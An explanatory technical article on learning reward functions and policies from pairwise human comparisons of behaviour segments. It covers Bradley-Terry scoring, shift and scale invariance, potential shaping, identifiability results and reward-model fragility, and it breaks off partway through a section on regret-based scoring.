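# Learning from pairwise comparisons of behaviour segments: scoring rules, their invariances and their regularisation

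## How comparisons of behaviour become a training signal

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Standard reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for everything the agent does. In preference-based methods, a person instead watches a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of short clips and picks one clip from each pair. An algorithm then turns these choices into a reward function or directly into a rule for acting. Almost all of these algorithms score each clip and fit the differences between the scores. Changing both scores by the same amount therefore has no effect on training, which causes some of these algorithms' worst problems.

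Suppose a robot arm has to pull open a drawer, one of the simulated tasks in Yu, Quillen and colleagues' *Meta-World* (2019). At every time step the simulator supplies a *state* $s$, which is 39 numbers that include the position of the gripper, how far open it is, and where the object and the goal are. The arm then carries out an *action* $a$, which is four numbers, three for a small movement of the gripper and one for the force in its fingers. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that picks actions from states, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible action. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for each step. *Meta-World* scales its rewards from 0 to 10, where 10 means the arm has solved the task.

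The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most versions multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected return. The return is averaged in this way because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

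### Why people compare clips

Somebody has to write the reward function, which is feasible when the task is to move a drawer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is not clear what function of the sensor readings would work for a robot that has to scramble an egg. The paper scaled learning from human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the reward. A roughly approximated reward function tends to produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Demonstrations are an alternative, but people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a shape unlike their own. *PrefO2O* (2026) similarly favours comparisons because people can make a relative judgement more easily than they can give precise guidance about each action.

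Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also tested whether the algorithm learns less from comparisons, using a simulated judge that gave either the true total reward of each clip or only a preference between two clips. On simulated robotics tasks the comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari games, where the experimenters had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method consistently did better. Comparisons can therefore help the algorithm as well as the human raters, at least in robotics. However, they discard the absolute level of quality, since a rater can prefer one clip while thinking both are bad.

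A *segment* is a short sequence of states and actions from a longer run of behaviour:

$$\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_k, a_k).$$

The segments in Christiano and colleagues' experiments lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. Earlier researchers had asked raters to compare whole runs. By using short segments instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Segments can be too short, however, because raters need time to understand what is going on, and single frames turned out to be much less informative than segments. The two segments in a pair usually begin in different states, so a rater may be comparing a clumsy arm that started next to the handle with a skilful one that started on the far side of the table.

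The rater's answer is the *preference label* $y$. Let $y = 1$ if the rater prefers the first segment, $y = 0$ if the rater prefers the second, and $y = \tfrac12$ if the rater judges them equally good. Papers use different numbers for these answers. Christiano and colleagues also let raters say that they could not compare the segments, and discarded those pairs. The *preference dataset* is the resulting list of triples $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)$.

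### From a label to a loss

The methods part ways over how to score a segment and agree on nearly everything after that. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, write the common form for an arbitrary score. Let $S(\sigma)$ be the number that a method gives to a segment, usually a sum of one term per step. The predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is

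$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{S(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first score increases relative to the second. This assumption about how people choose is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other. Some versions divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, which controls how confident the prediction is for a given gap.

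The model describes people only roughly. It implies that raters almost never err when the gap between two segments is large enough, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

Training consists of adjusting the scores until the predictions match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

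$$L = -\,y \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - (1-y)\log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1],$$

and the algorithm minimises its average over the dataset.

Suppose the gripper grasps the drawer handle in clip A and hovers above the table in clip B, and the current scores are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the person picks B, the loss is much larger, about 1.70, because the model gave B a probability of only 0.18. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.95, and bringing the scores closer together reduces it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a loss to which ties contribute nothing.

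When the person picks A, the derivative of the loss is $-(1 - 0.82) = -0.18$ with respect to A's score and $+0.18$ with respect to B's. The two derivatives are always equal and opposite, so the loss does not constrain the sum of the scores.

### Shift invariance and degenerate scores

Add the same constant $c$ to both scores and it cancels:

$$\big(S(\sigma^1) + c\big) - \big(S(\sigma^2) + c\big) = S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2).$$

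Adding a constant $c$ to the scores of both segments in a pair leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. The prediction depends on the scores only through this difference, and the loss depends on them only through the prediction, so neither changes. This is called *shift invariance*. If no segment appears in more than one comparison, each pair can have a different $c$ without changing the loss over the whole dataset.

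The drawer example shows what that permits. In each row the person has picked clip A.

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Predicted chance of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 102.0 | 100.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| −8.0 | −9.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| −8.0 | −12.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Suppose the score measures how closely a policy's behaviour resembles a clip. The policy in the third row resembles the preferred clip, A, far less than the policy in the first row does, but has the same loss. The policy in the fourth row resembles A as little as the third does and resembles B even less, and its loss is a tenth as large. A score is *degenerate* when it stays equally good, or keeps improving, along a path that leads away from the preferred behaviour. The equally good path follows from shift invariance. The path that keeps improving also depends on the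 loss for a clear preference falling towards zero as the gap widens without ever reaching it. An optimiser can therefore always reduce the loss a little by pushing the rejected segment's score further down, even if the preferred segment's score falls too.

### Two routes to a policy

The older and more common route builds the score from a reward function. The algorithm fits a reward model to the comparisons, and a standard reinforcement learning method then looks for a policy with a high return under that model. Yang and colleagues note that reward models overfit when labels are few. On simulated walking tasks, they found that learned rewards bunched towards the middle of the range and matched the true rewards badly, and that a policy derived from them had a much lower return than one derived from the true rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes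 the usual difficulties of the reinforcement learning stage, where some algorithms have very noisy gradient estimates and others have unstable value estimates.

The direct route drops the reward model and scores a segment with a function of the policy itself, such as the probability the policy gives to the actions in the segment. The algorithm then adjusts the policy until the loss is low. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no later search for a policy with high return.

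Whether shift invariance matters depends largely on how the comparisons are turned into a training signal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) provides a test for reward functions. Many reward functions may fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the application at hand. If the aim is to find a best policy, it is enough that every reward function compatible with the comparisons has the same best policies as the true one.

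Adding a constant to the reward of every step is harmless when all runs are equally long. If a reward model for the drawer gives 1 extra point per step, two segments of 25 steps each gain 25 points, so the loss does not change. The return of every policy also rises by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) states the general result that preferences cannot reveal a uniform shift in the returns of all runs, and that such a shift does not affect the choice of policy. A shift that raises one pair of segments but not another can also leave the loss unchanged, but it does alter which behaviour looks best overall.

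On the direct route, the policy is the final product, so there is no later step in which the constant could drop out. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) scores a policy by its distance from each segment. A policy at distance 0.2 from the preferred segment and 1.2 from the rejected one gets the same loss as a policy at distances 5.2 and 6.2. The first policy does roughly what the rater liked, while the second does something else entirely, and the data don't show whether anyone would like it. This invariance is harmful because the loss doesn't distinguish the worse policy from the better one, so which of them training produces depends on the starting point, the optimiser and any extra penalty the designer has added.

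### Offline and online data

Where the segments come from also affects how far a policy can drift along such a path unnoticed. With online data, the agent keeps acting during training, and raters judge segments of its latest behaviour. In the offline setting, as Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) define it in *D4RL*, the algorithm gets a fixed set of recorded steps and has no access to the environment. The policy that produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*, and it is usually not available to the algorithm. Offline preference learning typically starts from a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. An and colleagues used between 100 and 500 human labels per task.

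Online comparisons, unlike offline ones, let raters correct a policy that drifts into useless behaviour, because that behaviour appears in the next clips they compare. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using comparisons from a simulated judge, all collected at the beginning. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This setting was less restrictive than a true offline one, since the agent could still play the game and only the comparisons had stopped.

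The weak point of offline learning is the *out-of-distribution action*, an action that does not occur in the training data for that state. Hejna and colleagues show that with a finite dataset many policies reach the same minimum of their loss, including policies that put a high probability on actions absent from the data. The comparisons do not include these actions, so they provide no evidence against them. Such a policy may reach states that the recordings never covered, where its behaviour is close to arbitrary.

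Most experiments with direct methods use one of two benchmarks, D4RL or MetaWorld. D4RL contains fixed datasets, typically of a million steps each, for simulated tasks that include walking robots, mazes, a robotic hand and a kitchen, along with simulators for testing the finished policy. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes D4RL as still the default offline benchmark, but regenerates its tasks because the original datasets depend on unmaintained software. MetaWorld, the source of the drawer example, consists of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, and its standard measure is the arm's success rate. Its reward functions changed at some point without proper documentation, and *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) warns that results obtained with the old and new rewards are not comparable.

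## Summed rewards and what comparisons leave undetermined

The simplest way to score a segment is to give each step a reward and add the rewards up. The sum is the segment's *partial return*. With a learned reward function $\hat r$, the score is

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scored each segment by its partial return, the sum of its rewards. The research they built on had dealt with much smaller problems, where the reward could be a weighted sum of hand-coded features. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found that nearly all influential recent work on learning rewards from comparisons still used the partial return.

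### The 2017 algorithm

Three processes run in parallel. The first runs the current policy in the simulator and improves it by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. The second picks pairs of segments from those runs and sends them to a rater. The third keeps refitting the reward function to the rater's answers.

The sum has no discount, so a good event counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as modelling a rater who doesn't care when things happen within the clip, and they say a discount would also have been reasonable. The policy learner does discount, by a factor of 0.995 per step in the robotics tasks. At that rate, the last step of a 60-step clip would count for about three quarters as much as the first.

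To choose pairs, the algorithm trains an *ensemble*, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labelled pairs. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the rater those on which the models' predictions vary most. The authors call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The algorithm normalises each model's output separately and gives the policy learner the average as its reward.

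The allowance for random answers changes the prediction to

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = 0.05 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2))}},$$

which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. A wrong click on an obvious pair therefore costs at most $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model that cost has no upper limit.

The loss also includes an $\ell_2$ penalty proportional to the sum of the network's squared weights. For each model, the algorithm holds back $1/e$ (about 37%) of the labels and adjusts the penalty's strength to keep the loss on these labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels.

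Finally, the algorithm shifts the learned rewards to a mean of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues justify the shift on the grounds that the comparisons don't determine the position of the rewards, and they call the scale arbitrary too. Whether these conventions are harmless depends on the task, as the sections below on constants and scale explain.

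### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

The first experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each. Other runs used 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched standard reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The authors suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

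Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There, human labels did clearly better, apparently because raters were instructed to prefer robots that stood upright. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs, so small differences between the two mean little.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated labels, the agent matched or came close to standard reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert but eventually came close, and it never matched standard reinforcement learning on Space Invaders and Breakout. On most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on simulated labels, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on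 human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat one trained on the real score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and a two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. They estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for a run cost about \$25, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further.

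### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises a segment's score by $c$ times its length, written $|\sigma|$. The difference between two scores then changes by

$$c\,\big(|\sigma^1| - |\sigma^2|\big),$$

which is zero when both segments have the same length. That is the usual case. All the Atari clips, for instance, were 25 steps long. The comparisons therefore carry no information about $c$.

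The constant added to each step's reward matters in tasks that can end early. Suppose a run ends when the robot arm has opened the drawer, or after 100 steps if it hasn't. The true reward is −2 for each step the gripper spends away from the handle and −1 for each step it spends holding the handle. Adding 3 to the reward at every step changes these to 1 and 2.

| Behaviour | Steps away from handle | Steps holding handle | True return | Return with 3 added |
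|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer at once | 10 | 10 | −30 | 30 |
| Holds the handle until time runs out | 10 | 90 | −110 | 190 |

Under both reward functions, holding the handle beats being away from it by 1 per step, so both predict the same answer for every pair of equally long clips. Under the true reward the best policy opens the drawer quickly. With the constant added, the best policy never opens it, because opening it stops the supply of positive rewards. In general, if a shorter run of $T_1$ steps has true return $G_1$ and a longer run of $T_2$ steps has a lower return $G_2$, their order flips once

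$$c > \frac{G_1 - G_2}{T_2 - T_1}.$$

Here the threshold is $80/80 = 1$. A negative constant has the opposite effect. If a walking robot's run ends when it falls, and the learned reward is below zero at every step, the best policy is to fall over immediately.

Normalising the rewards to a mean of zero sets the constant by convention, which can give the wrong value. If the two kinds of step in the drawer example occur equally often, their mean reward is −1.5, so normalisation adds 1.5 to every step, which exceeds the threshold.

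Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. In the robotics tasks, they replaced the rules that end a run, for example when the robot falls, with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game. They said they did this because a rule for ending runs reveals information about the task. Removing these rules also means that adding a constant to the reward can no longer change which policy is best.

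Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model is not guaranteed to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies when runs of different lengths are possible from the same state. One fix is to set the reward after the end of a run to zero and include clips that continue past the end. If the drawer opens at step 4 of a 10-step clip, the constant $c$ then adds $4c$ to that clip but $10c$ to a clip in which the drawer stays shut, so comparing them provides evidence about $c$. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 segment pairs with synthetic labels to each of its datasets to compensate for the same weakness. These labels add information that the human comparisons lacked, so they help only if they are correct.

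### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $k$ keeps all segments and all policies in the same order, so the best policy stays the same, but the predicted probabilities change. A gap of 1.5 between two scores gives a probability of 0.82. Doubling the rewards raises this to 0.95, and quadrupling them to 0.998. The scale therefore reflects how consistent the raters are. If they choose clip A over clip B 82 times out of 100, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$, and a larger or smaller scale fits worse.

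The data determine the scale of the rewards only relative to the temperature that divides the scores, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which builds a reward as a weighted mixture of several given rewards, removes this ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1. The choices then determine both the weights and the temperature, provided the comparisons are varied enough.

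Perfectly consistent labels remove the information about scale. Suppose some reward function ranks the preferred segment higher in every pair, with gaps $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \ldots$, all positive. The total loss after multiplying that reward by $k$ is

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-k\Delta_i}\right).$$

Every term falls as $k$ grows but none reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum and an optimiser can keep enlarging the rewards for as long as it runs. This situation is common because simulated raters that always prefer the higher true reward never give contradictory labels. Small human datasets usually have only one label per pair, and a flexible network may be able to fit all the labels.

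Weight regularisation stops the growth. In the simplest case, the reward has one weight $k$ and there is one pair, with a gap of $k$. The loss with an $\ell_2$ penalty of strength $\mu$ is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-k}\right) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}k^2,$$

and its minimum lies where $\mu k = 1/(1+e^k)$.

| Penalty strength $\mu$ | Gap at the minimum | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
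| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 1 |

The rater's answer is the same in all four rows, and the model's confidence depends only on the penalty the designer chose. When the labels are consistent, the predicted probabilities are therefore a poor measure of how sure the rater was.

The allowance for random answers does not solve this. It raises the lowest possible loss per pair from 0 to $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$, but the loss still falls as the gap grows. It also makes the scale harder to determine when the comparisons come from a careful human, because no finite gap gives a probability of 0.95 or more. If raters pick the better clip of some pair 97% of the time, the best-fitting gap for that pair is infinite.

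Normalisation then discards whatever scale the penalty produced. This is reasonable because only the order of policies matters in the end, although the size of the rewards still affects training. Christiano and colleagues gave their agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varying their actions. If the learned rewards are ten times as large, the same bonus has a tenth of the weight relative to them.

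### Potential shaping

Take any function of state $\Phi$, known as a *potential*, and add its change over each step to the reward:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Over a segment the intermediate potentials cancel, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$S'(\sigma) = S(\sigma) + \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}}).$$

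With a discount factor $\gamma$, the added term is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the potential $\Phi$ is zero in any state that ends the run, this term changes the return of a whole run by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. No policy can influence the starting state, so the best policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999).

Segments start and end in different states, so potential shaping changes their scores. Suppose the potential is 3 when the gripper is on the handle and 0 elsewhere. In clip A the gripper moves from the table to the handle, with a true sum of 0. In clip B the gripper is already on the handle and pulls the drawer part of the way, with a true sum of 2. The true reward predicts that a rater prefers B with probability 0.88. After shaping, A scores 3 and B still scores 2, so the probability drops to 0.27. The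 two reward functions have the same best policies but predict opposite preferences. If raters judge by summed reward, which Knox and colleagues dispute, enough comparisons will rule out the shaped reward, even though it would have trained the arm just as well.

Comparisons of equally long clips thus rule out some reward functions that would have led to the right policy, and cannot rule out others that lead to the wrong one. The two cases are closely related, because in a discounted task whose runs never end, adding a constant to every step *is* potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a potential of −300 in every state adds $0.99 \cdot (-300) + 300 = 3$ to each step. If a run can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state, so the step that ends the run gains 300 instead of 3. Those 300 points equal the discounted total of receiving 3 points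 per step forever. Adding only the constant omits this compensation, so the arm in the earlier example avoids finishing its task.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity remains with infinite data. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and rewards that may depend on the whole *transition* (the state, the action and the next state). Labels come from exactly the process the learning algorithm assumes, which is either noisy, following the Bradley-Terry model on discounted returns with a known temperature, or noiseless, with the rater always preferring the higher return.

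| What the rater compares | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, noisy | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole runs, noisy | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Segments of any length, noiseless | Always positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some tasks, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zeros at zero |
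| Whole runs, noiseless | At least positive scaling, potential shaping as for noisy whole runs, and rewards of unreachable transitions; the full list is unknown |
| Probability distributions over whole runs, noiseless | Exactly positive scaling, potential shaping as for noisy whole runs, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

An impossible transition is one that the environment never produces. An unreachable one doesn't occur in any run from a starting state.

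Noisy comparisons of segments determine both the additive constant and the scale of the reward, but this result relies on two assumptions. The scale is determined because the temperature is known, and the constant because raters compare segments of different lengths, including an empty segment. An empty segment has a return of 0, so at a temperature of 1 the reward of a single step is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers that step to the empty segment. If raters prefer the step 88% of the time, its reward is about 2.

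It is hard to imagine asking a person whether a twentieth of a second of robot footage is better than no footage. Comparing one-step clips with two-step clips would also reveal the constant, but only if people add up rewards and so prefer a pleasant clip when it is longer. If all clips have equal length, the constant is undetermined. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work, so their strongest theorem doesn't cover the experiments people usually run.

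Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones. The drawer example shows why this matters. The arm can pull steadily, which always opens the drawer halfway, or yank, which opens it fully half the time and otherwise makes the gripper slip, after which the run earns nothing. We can compare two possible reward functions.

| | Steady pull | Yank succeeds | Yank fails | Average for yanking | Best action |
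|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Yank |
| Second reward | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Steady pull |

A rater who never errs ranks a successful yank above a steady pull, and a steady pull above a failed yank, under either reward. The labels are therefore identical however many the experimenter collects, even though the best action differs between the two rewards. A rater who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would prefer the successful yank to the steady pull 88% of the time under the first reward and 62% under the second. The error rate therefore indicates how much better one outcome is than another, which an agent needs to know whenever its actions have uncertain results. Skalse and colleagues warn that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people err for other reasons, such as tiredness or a confusing camera angle, the fitted reward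 gaps will reflect those instead.

The range given for noiseless comparisons of segments comes from two small examples in the paper's proof. One has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice is worth $1+\gamma$, the same as taking the second action once. A rater who reports this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their common scale undetermined. The other example has a single rewarded step, and all later rewards are zero. Any positive reward for that step gives the same ranking.

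Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in a fixed environment, both kinds of noisy comparison suffice to find a best policy, while noiseless ones in general do not. The guarantee weakens when the environment changes. If the real robot arm can reach positions that the simulator rules out, the comparisons collected in the simulator provide no information about the rewards there, so the learned values depend on how the network extrapolates.

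Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this kind of analysis only sorts problems into safe and unsafe, without measuring how bad an unsafe one is. They add that most algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit the data. In the drawer example, with rewards between 0 and 1, an arm that always yanks can lose up to 0.5 on average compared with the best policy, because a steady pull might be worth as much as a full opening. An arm that always pulls steadily can lose just as much, because a steady pull might be worth nothing. An arm that tosses a coin to choose between the two loses at most 0.25. This remaining loss measures how uninformative the comparisons are for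 this decision, and only other information can reduce it. Their practical algorithm covers a narrower problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it only in a proof-of-concept experiment.

### When the comparisons are incomplete or the raters differ

Real datasets contain only some of the possible pairs. The comparison graph has a point for each segment and a line between any two segments that a rater has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, defines identifiability relative to this graph. If the graph splits into separate pieces, a different constant can be added to the scores in each piece without affecting the fit to the comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

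With summed rewards, comparisons can leave a more harmful ambiguity than a single constant added to every step. Suppose raters compare clips at the drawer handle only with other clips at the handle, and clips far from it only with other clips far from it. Adding 5 to every step far from the handle then leaves the loss unchanged but makes staying away from the drawer the best policy, even if all runs are equally long. In practice, one neural network assigns rewards to both groups, and its architecture and training determine the offset between them, because no rater compared clips across the groups.

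A second problem arises when the model must estimate the raters' reliability as well as the reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust parameter that multiplies the gap between scores and is negative for an expert who systematically picks the worse segment. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust parameter leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot determine whether most experts are right or systematically wrong. The paper relies on a reliable majority and on the reward's initial values in training to recover the correct signs.

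*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater's choice as depending on the difference in reward, how much attention the rater pays, and a default leaning towards one of the options. Suppose raters choose A over B 82% of the time, or log-odds of 1.5. A reward gap of 1.5 in favour of A with no default leaning explains this, but so does a gap of 1 in favour of B with a default leaning of 2.5 towards A. If the defaults are unrestricted, any reward function fits the data, and neither more comparisons nor a larger network helps. This is a worst case, because an experimenter can weaken some leanings, such as one towards the left-hand clip, by swapping the two sides. Still, it shows how much of the identification in Skalse and colleagues' theorems comes from assuming that choices depend on reward alone.

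Absolute judgements can supply some of the information that comparisons leave out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a reward model that predicts an average quality and a spread for each language-model answer. Comparisons alone determine neither value, but the paper proves that adding two absolute labels, which record whether an answer clears each of two quality thresholds, determines both. A similar label for robot clips, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", would fix the constant. However, this would bring back the absolute judgements that Christiano and colleagues avoided because their raters gave them less consistently than comparisons.

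### Training a new policy on a learned reward

A learned reward function should be usable for training a new agent. Most papers evaluate only the policy that trained alongside the reward model, and that policy may behave well even if the final reward function is poor. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) test whether a new agent can learn from the reward function. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model, which also supplies the segments for comparison, the *sampler*. After training the sampler, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a *relearner*, a new policy with random initial weights. They then measure both policies by the true reward.

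The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a cost for effort. A simulated rater labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments according to the Bradley-Terry model. The sampler's training between rounds of comparisons varied from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. Each setting had ten learned reward functions, with five relearners trained on each, for a total of 50 relearners.

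Training the samplers for longer improved them but made the relearners worse. The authors suggest that a sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all its segments show good running, whereas segments from 1 million steps cover bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. With mostly good running in the dataset, the reward model is fitted to few comparisons between stumbling and slightly better stumbling, and a new policy needs that distinction at the start. The original sampler avoided this problem because it learned its first steps from earlier versions of the reward model. This explanation fits the data, but the authors present it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately, for instance by adding comparisons of bad behaviour to the 8-million-step dataset.

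A second experiment concerned rewards in places the sampler rarely visits. A wall with a two-cell gap divided a grid of 20 by 20 cells into an inside and an outside room, and the true reward favoured staying inside. Over 20 random seeds, some relearners trained on a single reward network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. These failures arose because the samplers spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons covered the outside room. Maps of the learned reward showed that the network sometimes assigned cells there a higher reward than any cell inside, and a relearner that found such a cell went there and stayed.

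Averaging five reward networks removed the failures. All relearners then did at least as well as their samplers, while the samplers' performance barely changed. The five networks tend to have their false peaks in different cells, so averaging flattens them. Christiano and colleagues had introduced the ensemble mainly to choose informative pairs, and evaluating only the sampler would have missed this other benefit.

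Longer sampler training did not harm relearners in a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, where they did slightly better than their samplers. However, the distance between the learned rewards and the true one began to grow after 400,000 training steps, even though the relearners' performance held up. This distance was measured with EPIC, which removes differences due to potential shaping and scale before comparing reward functions. A reward function can therefore get measurably worse, in ways that neither shaping nor scale explains, before any policy performs worse because of it.

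All these experiments used simple tasks and simulated labels that obeyed the assumed model exactly, so the failures cannot come from human error or from a wrong theory of how people choose. The failures also do not contradict the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, which assume unlimited comparisons of every possible segment. With 2,000 comparisons drawn from the sampler's own behaviour, large parts of the reward function rest on little or no evidence, and the sampler's good performance does not reveal this.

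## Scoring a segment by regret

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. Suppose the robot arm gets a reward of 1 when its gripper reaches the drawer handle and 0 at every other step. In one clip the gripper moves towards the handle without reaching it, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a partial return of 0, so the summed-reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. The same problem arises in chess and football, where the reward stays constant until the game ends, and in any task that gives a fixed negative reward per step until the agent reaches a goal.

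Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it avoids an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second contains a collision, but the second shows much better driving.

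### Regret and optimal advantage

The *optimal value* $V^*(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and only then acts as well as possible. Their difference is the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment with $n$ actions is the discounted sum of these shortfalls, and the score is regret with the sign reversed:

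$$S(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

The score is never above zero, and it equals zero only if every action in the segment is a best action.

If the environment is deterministic, each action leads to exactly one next state, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. For a segment of two actions, the score is then

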